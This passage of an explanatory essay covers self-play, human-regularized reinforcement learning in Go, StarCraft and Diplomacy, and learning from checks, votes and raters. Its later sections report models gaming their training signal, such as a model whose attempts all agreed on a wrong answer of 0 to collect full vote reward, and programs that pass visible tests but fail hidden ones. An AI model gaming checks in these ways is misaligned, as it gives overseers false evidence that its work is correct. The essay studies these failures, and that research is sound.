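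Go also allows nearly unlimited practice. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, so in less than two and a half hours it had played as many games as the original AlphaGo's human training set contained. This practice took a lot of computation. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main run for Go used the equivalent of one specialised chip running for 41 years. KataGo, which also started from random play, later surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. However much computation a company had, it could not try thousands of ten-year business strategies in an afternoon.

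The third feature is that every finished game has a clear winner under the rules, so the network gets a correct result to learn from without any human judgment. This also allows training to correct the network's mistakes. If the value network wrongly rates a certain kind of position as winning, the program will play for that position, lose, and learn from the loss. If people had scored the games by how promising the moves looked, they might have marked Move 37 as an error.

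Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A beginner who played only champions would almost always lose and learn little about which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was always about as strong as itself, so either side could win. A scientist working on a disease has no such opponent, and the problem's difficulty does not adjust to the scientist's ability.

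Some fields share only part of this. Formal mathematics has exact rules and an automatic check of success, which DeepMind later used in its proof-writing system AlphaProof. The video game StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy also have rules and winners, but the strongest early programs for both, including DeepMind's AlphaStar for StarCraft, used human play.

Learning from scratch also requires that a beginner sometimes succeed. In Go, one player wins even when both move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A program that wrote random characters would almost never produce a valid proof of an interesting theorem, so it would get no reward to learn from. If it first learned to imitate human proofs, it might succeed often enough for RL to begin.

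## What is gained and lost by keeping a learner close to human play?

AlphaGo's developers used self-play to improve a policy network that had learned from human games, and nothing in the reward kept the network close to those games. Other developers have used human-regularized RL to limit how far a program drifts from human play. The program earns reward as usual but receives a penalty for departing from a model of how people behave.

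### The price of an unusual move

Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the human model gives to action $a$, $V(a)$ the average reward that follows the action, and $\pi$ the program's policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,V(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the human model. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary RL, and as $\lambda$ grows, the best policy approaches pure imitation.

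Raising $\pi(a)$ slightly changes the total at a rate of $V(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda$. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving some probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\tau(a)\,e^{V(a)/\lambda}$$

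where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well.

Suppose that in the earlier chess position, capturing the knight is worth 0.2, castling 0 and the winning rook sacrifice 1, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

| | Capture | Castle | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
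| Human model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.2% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

Lowering the temperature of an imitator nearly eliminated the sacrifice. Lowering $\lambda$ has the opposite effect because the formula also includes how good each move is.

A rare move overtakes a popular one when its lead in value exceeds $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their human probabilities. If people play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 games, as Google estimated for Move 37, the rare move needs a lead of about 0.85 at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 0.085 at $\lambda = 0.01$. A small penalty lets the learner favor moves that people would almost never play. But a move with a human probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however good it is. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar suppression of improbable answers in language models.

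The human model can also be wrong about what people would do, and if it is overconfident, the penalty for departing from it can do more harm than good. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tests a model of a demonstrator whose typical actions earn 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers kept those typical actions fixed but increased the model's certainty about them. The penalty for any other action then became enormous, training became unstable, and the learner improved slowly or not at all.

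### StarCraft and the problem of finding a strategy

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and learn to control them, and every clumsy attempt would make it more likely to lose. Random exploration almost never completes such a sequence of steps.

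In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how DeepMind's AlphaStar used human games to get around this problem. The team first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then to imitate 16,000 wins by much stronger players. They then used RL, with a penalty for departing from the imitation network. In some training games, AlphaStar also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from a human game.

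DeepMind used smaller training runs, limited to one map and one of StarCraft's three races, to measure what each step contributed. On the rating scale for these runs, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
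| The same, with rewards for human build orders | 1540 |

Without human games, the program was worse than the very easy opponent. Starting from imitation fixed that, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points, compared with 464 when the program was also penalized for departing from human play. A program that starts from human play can quickly lose strategies it isn't currently using, and the penalty keeps them available.

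These runs were short, so they don't show that learning StarCraft from scratch is impossible. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at Dota 2, a comparably complex game, without learning from human games. But its developers simplified some of the rules and hand-designed rewards for intermediate achievements, so human knowledge guided its exploration in another way.

StarCraft strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only its latest copy may cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league. The main agents played against themselves and earlier versions, most often those they had trouble beating. DeepMind trained other agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and regularly reset many of them to the imitation network. In the smaller runs,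 adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 AI players. AlphaStar played anonymously online, with limits on its speed and its view of the map, and reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, while the networks trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. The top 0.2% is about 180 people, so this result does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best of them.

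### A little search makes an imitator more human

In chess and Go, a program can become much stronger and predict people better at the same time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a short tree search to the Maia chess models and to a network trained on professional Go games. They used AlphaGo's search formula, with the imitation network's probabilities as $P$. Earlier theoretical work showed that such a search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, whose strength is set by the constant $c$. A high $c$ keeps the search close to the human model, while a low $c$ gives more weight to its value estimates.

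The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly, using 50 simulations per move.

| Model | Imitation alone | With search, best $c$ | With search, lowest $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the imitation network and still predicted human moves better than that network did. Both sides drew their moves at random from their own probabilities, so part of the lead may come from the version with search playing less randomly. Jacob and colleagues did not test either version against human opponents.

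Prediction improved most for the strongest chess players, and even more when a Maia model predicted players rated above those it had learned from. This supports the explanation that Maia 1900 falls short of the players it learned from because they think several moves ahead and it does not. A short search supplies some of that lookahead. If the penalty is too weak, however, the program starts choosing moves that people would not find, and it predicts less accurately than the imitation network.

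### Diplomacy and the need for allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes down orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and it is very hard to win without such help. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

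In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further through self-play. They found that self-play made the agent better against other self-trained agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human data. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent trained on human games, but one copy of DORA did badly against six agents trained on human games.

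The two versions have the same map and nearly the same rules, but self-play has a guarantee only in the two-player version. In a balanced game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent, and self-play can approach it given enough computation. With more players, there can be many stable ways to play, each of which works only if the other players follow it too. For example, cars that learned to drive only among copies of themselves might all settle on the left side of the road. They would drive well together, but one of them would be dangerous in a country where people drive on the right.

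Jacob and colleagues addressed the problem with piKL, a planning method that applies the KL penalty during play. The program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a human model and estimates the value of their combinations. It then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy in response to the others. In iteration $t$, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

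Here $Q$ is the action's average reward against what the other players have done so far, and $\kappa$ is a temperature that shrinks as the iterations continue. When $\kappa$ reaches zero, the expression becomes $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the solution derived above.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation but scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitators. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. This mild penalty made the program stronger because the program's estimate of an action's value depends on what the other players will do.

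But the best reply to ordinary players is often to play better than they do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates the two roles of $\lambda$. Its method, DiL-piKL, assumes that players vary in how closely they follow the human model, and draws each player's $\lambda$ from a range of values. The program then chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$, which leaves it free to look for the best response while still predicting that others will play like people. The team also used the method in self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus.

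The team ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. An average player would score one seventh, or about 14%.

| Agent | Role of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
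| BRBot | Opponents that imitate people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament can't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human participants, or even BRBot. It is much stronger evidence that human data helped, because DORA scored only about half as much as either version of Diplodocus.

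Starting from human games and then training by self-play alone was not enough. In a separate test against a varied group of programs, an agent trained this way scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28 to 29% for Diplodocus. Agents trained without a penalty for departing from human play matched human moves less and less often as training continued.

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages. Earlier experiments had found that programs trained by self-play could invent languages that worked well between copies of the same program but that people couldn't understand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner trained by human-regularized self-play. The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages between human players.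 On its own, it would have imitated how those players negotiate, but in Cicero the planner first chooses actions for Cicero and for the player it is addressing, and the language model then writes a message that fits them.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. According to Meta AI (2022), which built it, people often preferred working with Cicero to other human players. Its score and rank do not show that it surpassed the best human players.

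These games suggest that human data serves two purposes. In a two-player contest with exact rules, it mainly reduces how much a program has to explore. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, and AlphaStar might have needed it less with far more computation. When a program has to cooperate or negotiate with people, human data provides information about their conventions. Self-play cannot replace this information, because those conventions help determine which actions succeed.

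A learner that follows those conventions may also miss better ones. Six copies of DORA might cooperate in ways that would serve human players better than the players' own habits, but a single agent that tries a new convention among people who don't know it will usually lose. People would have to learn the convention first, as Go players learned from AlphaGo's unusual moves.

### Two directions of the penalty

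The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and the two orders discourage opposite kinds of change. The penalty used so far, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, is the reverse direction. Imitation training minimises the forward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$.

| | Abandoning a move people often play | Often playing a move people almost never play |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse penalty | Cheap | Very costly |
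| Forward penalty | Very costly | Cheap |

With the forward penalty, the best policy has a different form, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu - V(a)}$$

The constant $\mu$ is higher than the value of any action and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the chess example with $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives the capture 7.4%, castling 3.0% and the sacrifice 89.6%. Under the reverse penalty, the two weaker moves shared only about 0.2%. At $\lambda = 0.01$, they would still share about 1% under the forward penalty but practically nothing under the reverse one. The forward penalty is therefore better at preserving some probability for alternatives in case the program has misjudged them. It also penalizes new moves only lightly, but it doesn't encourage the program to try them.

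Jacob and colleagues used both directions of the penalty, since tree search corresponds to the forward direction and piKL uses the reverse. They found that the choice of direction mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) compared the two directions in chess. They started from a strong network trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero's search and improved it through 2,000 steps of self-play without search. The penalty kept the learner close to this network, not to human players, but the experiment still bears on how far RL can move a learner from its starting point.

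Without a penalty, the network came to play a single opening almost every time, putting 99.9% of its probability on one four-move sequence. Both penalties prevented this, though the reverse penalty left play about twice as concentrated as the forward one. On the hardest puzzles, the forward penalty also preserved more of the probability of playing the full solution. But the best version with each penalty gained only about 16 rating points, so neither produced a clearly stronger player.

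Overall accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to about 94.9%. The researchers then tested the improved networks on the 6,840 positions in those puzzles where the starting network had chosen a wrong move.

| Starting probability of the correct move | Positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

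In 71% of the failures, the starting network had ranked the correct move second, and training corrected 29% of those. It corrected none of the 186 positions where the correct move had ranked sixth or lower. Self-play had mostly promoted moves that the network already ranked near the top.

This is to be expected when a program learns only from moves it happens to try. If it plays a winning move once in a hundred similar positions, it has few chances to learn that the move wins. But the 5% threshold may not be a general limit. The training was short, at about two million moves, and the researchers analysed these corrections only in networks trained with a penalty, which may have held back some improbable moves. AlphaGo Zero's search gave neglected moves a growing bonus, so it did not rely on chance to try them.

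## How can a system improve when nobody can show it a better answer?

AlphaGo Zero had no examples of good play, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, so training could favour the moves that led to wins. Many other tasks offer a weaker form of this advantage, because a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. A system may therefore be better at recognising good answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Such a system can generate many answers, pick out the good ones and learn from them, even if no person could have supplied them.

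### Finding an answer and checking it

Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers is an example of answers that are easier to check than to find. Confirming that 53 × 61 = 3233 takes one multiplication, but finding a factor of 3233 by trying the primes in order takes 16 divisions. With much larger primes, the difference is so great that internet security depends on it, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. Similarly, a program can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, even if finding the proof took years.

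Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the gap for a model that scores its own answers. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $w(x,y)$ be a weight based on the model's own score for that answer. Reweighting gives a new policy

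$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y|x)\,w(x,y)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The gap is the resulting gain in average reward, $R(\pi_w) - R(\pi)$. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers the model accepts and 0 for those it rejects. If 40% of all its answers are right but 70% of those it accepts are, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that accepts answers at random has a gap of zero.

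### Sample, check, train, repeat

A training loop can turn this gap into lasting improvement:

1. The model produces many answers to each problem.
2. A check discards the answers that fail.
3. Training teaches the model to imitate the answers that remain.
4. The improved model starts again at step 1.

The third step is ordinary imitation learning. As in AlphaGo Zero's training, imitation still limits how good the model can get within each round, but that limit rises from one round to the next because the remaining answers are better on average than the full set the model produced.

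Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 5% of the time and samples 64 answers to each. The probability that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

and on average 3.2 of the 64 are right. With 1,000 such problems, the model would solve about 50 on its first attempts. If a perfect check discards the wrong answers, training can use about 3,200 correct solutions, covering some 960 of the problems.

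The model can then start to solve harder problems. If each attempt at a harder problem initially has a 0.1% chance of success, sampling 64 attempts per problem yields correct solutions to about 6% of them. If training on the easier problems raises that chance to 1%, the next round yields solutions to about 47%.

This method is a form of expert iteration, in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and the improved apprentice then becomes part of a better expert. In AlphaGo Zero, the network was the apprentice and the network plus its search was the expert. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a language model with 6 billion weights, starting with a handful of worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the right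 answer. After each round, they retrained the original model on the reasoning they had kept.

At the start, the model added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it was right 89.5% of the time on sums of numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. On a test of everyday common sense, it scored 72.5%, nearly matching a model 30 times its size trained to answer directly. People score 89% on that test, so the loop improved a weak model but did not make it better than humans.

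The check in this experiment covered only the final answer. Each common-sense question had five options, so a model that guessed at random would be right a fifth of the time. Any nonsense it wrote before a correct guess would enter the training data.

### Why the loop stalls

If none of the 64 answers is right, a perfect check discards them all and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. So they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This helps only with problems that somebody has already solved.

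A faulty check causes a different kind of failure. The table shows results for the model that starts out right 5% of the time, assuming that after each round the model reproduces exactly the mix of answers that passed.

| Check | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only right answers | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passes all right answers and a random tenth of wrong ones | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
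| Passes all right answers and always the same tenth of wrong ones | 5% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Passes half of right answers and 60% of wrong ones | 5% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Random errors in the check only slow the model's improvement. In each round, a right answer is ten times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the ratio of right to wrong answers grows tenfold. When the same wrong answers always pass, the first round removes all the others, and further rounds achieve nothing because the check accepts every mistake that remains.

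Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They found that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If $J$ is positive, the model's accuracy rises towards 100%, however noisy the check. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model comes to give mostly wrong answers. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs, using deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory also predicts that a model with no chance of finding a right answer will never start learning, but researchers disagree about whether RL can extend what a language model can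 do in practice.

The prediction of 100% accuracy holds only if $J$ stays positive. In the third row of the table, $J$ starts at 0.9, but after one round every wrong answer the model still gives passes the check, so $J$ is zero. Rad and colleagues note that a check's error rates can drift as the model changes. A check that looks reliable on a model's early answers may therefore be useless on its later ones.

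### What different checks can catch

| Check | How a wrong answer can pass | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one | Someone has to express the problem in a formal language |
| Software tests | The program fails only on inputs nobody tested | How many cases the tests cover |
| Physical experiment | Chance, or a measurement that misses what matters | Time and cost |
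| Human raters | The raters overlook the error | What people can recognise |
| The model itself | The model shares the mistake | What the model has already learned |

Proof checkers and experiments do not depend on anyone recognising a good idea in advance, so they do not limit a system to human-level performance. For example, a proof checker can accept a proof that no mathematician would have found promising. But problems in many fields cannot be stated formally, and experiments may be too slow to repeat over thousands of rounds of training.

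Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks have an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, can run on many answers at once, has little noise and can rank answers by quality. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these five properties within a few years. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties.

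The ranking property may be more important than this evidence suggests. Factoring a very large number has the other four properties, but a wrong pair of factors usually doesn't show how close the guess was, so a loop that starts with no correct samples has nothing to improve on. A program designing a more efficient chip layout, by contrast, can keep any small improvement and continue from there.

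Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work first, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics test or a set of tests for a program. A key lets a model learn from questions that people have already answered. To surpass people, the model has to apply what it learned to questions that have no key.

### Learning from judgments instead of demonstrations

Human raters can also teach a model to do better than human writers. Imitation training rewards a model for matching what a person demonstrates, whereas a rater only has to say which of two answers is better. People can often judge work they could not have produced, as in the example of the persuasive slogan.

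Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared the two approaches on posts from the website Reddit. They first trained language models to imitate the short summaries that people had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a rater chose the better of two summaries, and trained a reward model to predict these choices. For summaries $y_1$ and $y_0$ of post $x$, where the rater preferred $y_1$, the reward model's loss was

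$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, so training raises the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. Finally, the researchers used RL to train the summarizer to produce high-scoring summaries, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation model. The penalty kept the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores were more reliable.

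Raters preferred summaries from an RL model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. An imitation model ten times its size beat the human-written summaries only 43% of the time. A larger RL model, with 6.7 billion weights, won about 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Its summaries received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human ones and 20% for those of an imitation model of the same size. Cunningham cites this experiment as an example of using people's tacit knowledge.

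The imitation model came close to the people it imitated, as the argument for a ceiling predicts. Its training weighted good and bad human summaries equally and treated inventing a fact as no worse than choosing a different synonym. The raters' choices supplied the missing information about which summaries were better and which errors were worse. But the model imitated Reddit users summarizing their own posts, so the result is weak evidence about professional editors.

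The raters' judgment also limits how much the model can improve. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so many choices were close or a matter of taste. Training can average out some of this disagreement, but if almost every rater misses a subtle error, more ratings will teach the model to repeat it.

### When the model is its own judge

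A model that checks its own answers gets no outside information, so any improvement has to come from what it already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, say that such training cannot create new information, but argue that it can still help by "sharpening" the model, which means making it more likely to give answers that it already rates highly but seldom produces.

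A model may seldom produce its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts a solution with algebra 60% of the time and with geometry 40%. Algebra leads to six different solutions, each with an overall probability of 10%, while geometry always leads to the same one. If the model chooses the most probable option at every step, it starts with algebra and ends up with a solution that has a probability of 10%, even though the geometric solution has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable answer can be very hard when there are astronomically many possible answers, but computing the probability of any given answer is easy.

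Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often produced more correct answers than choosing the most probable token at each step. They also trained some of the models on these answers so that the models would give better answers without the extra sampling.

The mathematics shows how close sharpening is to denoising. In RL with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability $\pi(y|x)$ by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$. If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability, this becomes

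$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y|x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}$$

This is the formula for lowering the temperature, applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, it squares the probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 did for the chess moves. Like a vote, sharpening therefore strengthens any mistake the model makes more often than it gives the right answer.

Many researchers have used an actual vote as the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers the same question several times and earns reward for matching its most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the model in the earlier example gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong one 12% of the time, the probability of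 the right answer will approach 0.

Training on votes also rewards a model for giving the same answer on every attempt, even if that answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that trained on science questions in this way. After 846 steps, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sugar must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel after working out the right result. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, it received full reward.

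*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that the different rewards models generate for themselves all lead to early success and later collapse, and concludes that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences. Training on small sets of problems can prevent the collapse. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), some newer methods detect when right answers are disappearing from the model's votes and intervene, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Researchers have not settled when this training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some reported gains may come from test questions that leaked into the training data.

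The lack of new information matters more in some subjects than in others. A system could in principle find the factors of 3233 or derive a theorem from its axioms by calculation alone, but no amount of calculation will reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Even in mathematics, the model needs a reliable way to tell valid steps from invalid ones, and its own judgment may not be good enough. *Mind the Gap* reports that the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-improvement.

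### Combining weak checks

Several unreliable checks may work better together than any one of them alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines scores from 33 language models. A model with 70 billion weights gave 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each selection method chose one answer per question.

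| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| The model checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| Simple average of ten highly rated checkers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect check | 91.9% |

Having the model check its own answers scored slightly lower than taking its first answer. Weaver came within about 4 percentage points of the score a perfect check would give, and slightly outperformed o3-mini (86.7%), an OpenAI model trained extensively in reasoning.

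Weaver did much better than a simple average because it gives more weight to more accurate checkers. It estimates their accuracy from how often they agree, mostly without an answer key. If two equally accurate checkers make independent errors, they agree (both right or both wrong) with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, where $a$ is their accuracy. If they agree 82% of the time and are better than chance, each must be right 90% of the time. By comparing many pairs and using a few labelled examples, Weaver can estimate a separate accuracy for each checker.

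Checkers that share a mistake also agree, so this calculation would make them look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because the checkers had similar biases on hard questions. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to control for this dependence without using labelled answers. Their method typically matched or beat methods that use some labelled answers, including on very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam and the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

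*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that using a larger model to check answers brings no benefit when the problems are very easy or very hard, or when a strong model produced the answers. Strong models' errors are harder to detect, so checking may become less effective as a model approaches the level of the best humans.

One approach is to train the checker alongside the model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and looks for flaws in them, with a further check on whether the reported flaws are real. As the proofs became harder to judge, the developers spent more computation on checking them and used the results to train a better checker, without new human labels. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics. This is evidence that a checker can improve beyond its original human labels, though the checker is still a model and can be wrong.

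### Answers that pass and are wrong

The most common objection to all these methods is that a model trained or selected to pass a check will sometimes pass it with wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on a standard set of programming problems. They had models write at least 200 programs for each problem, kept those that passed the usual tests, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Many of those programs failed the hidden tests, and weaker models' programs failed more often.

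More attempts do not solve this. In the earlier example, where a check passes every right answer and the same tenth of wrong ones, an answer that passes is right 34% of the time, whether the model makes 64 attempts or 64 million. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models, however many attempts they made, could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. When they also penalized each wrong program that passed the tests, to represent the harm done by hidden bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

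*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) partly answers this question by showing that a model can improve even when many of the test results used to train it are wrong. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on short programming problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a problem, so that failing programs earned reward and working ones did not. The model's score on new problems was 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training with correct results. Reversing 20% of the results lowered the trained model's score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2, though the uncertainty is somewhat larger than these differences. Reversing 40% lowered the score substantially.

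If the results for a problem are reversed, training pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. When this happens with probability $p$, the average push is $1-2p$ times its normal size. The push is still 60% of normal at an error rate of 20%, and it falls to zero at 50%.

However, these errors changed randomly each time the model saw a problem, so the model could not learn to exploit them. The programs that fooled the tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment would have passed the same tests every time. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not represent such persistent blind spots.

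They came closer to doing so when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion weights and 0.70 with a judge of 4 billion, compared with 0.90 when it trained on real test results. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. With the weaker judge, the model still improved about half as much as it had with real tests.

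## Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities their pretraining lacked?

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to solve hard mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without the usual step of first training it to imitate worked solutions. Many researchers took the result as a sign that language models could discover new ways of reasoning, as AlphaGo Zero had discovered new moves. Others think RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce after pretraining. If they are right, what a model can do still depends on what it learned from its pretraining text.

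### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

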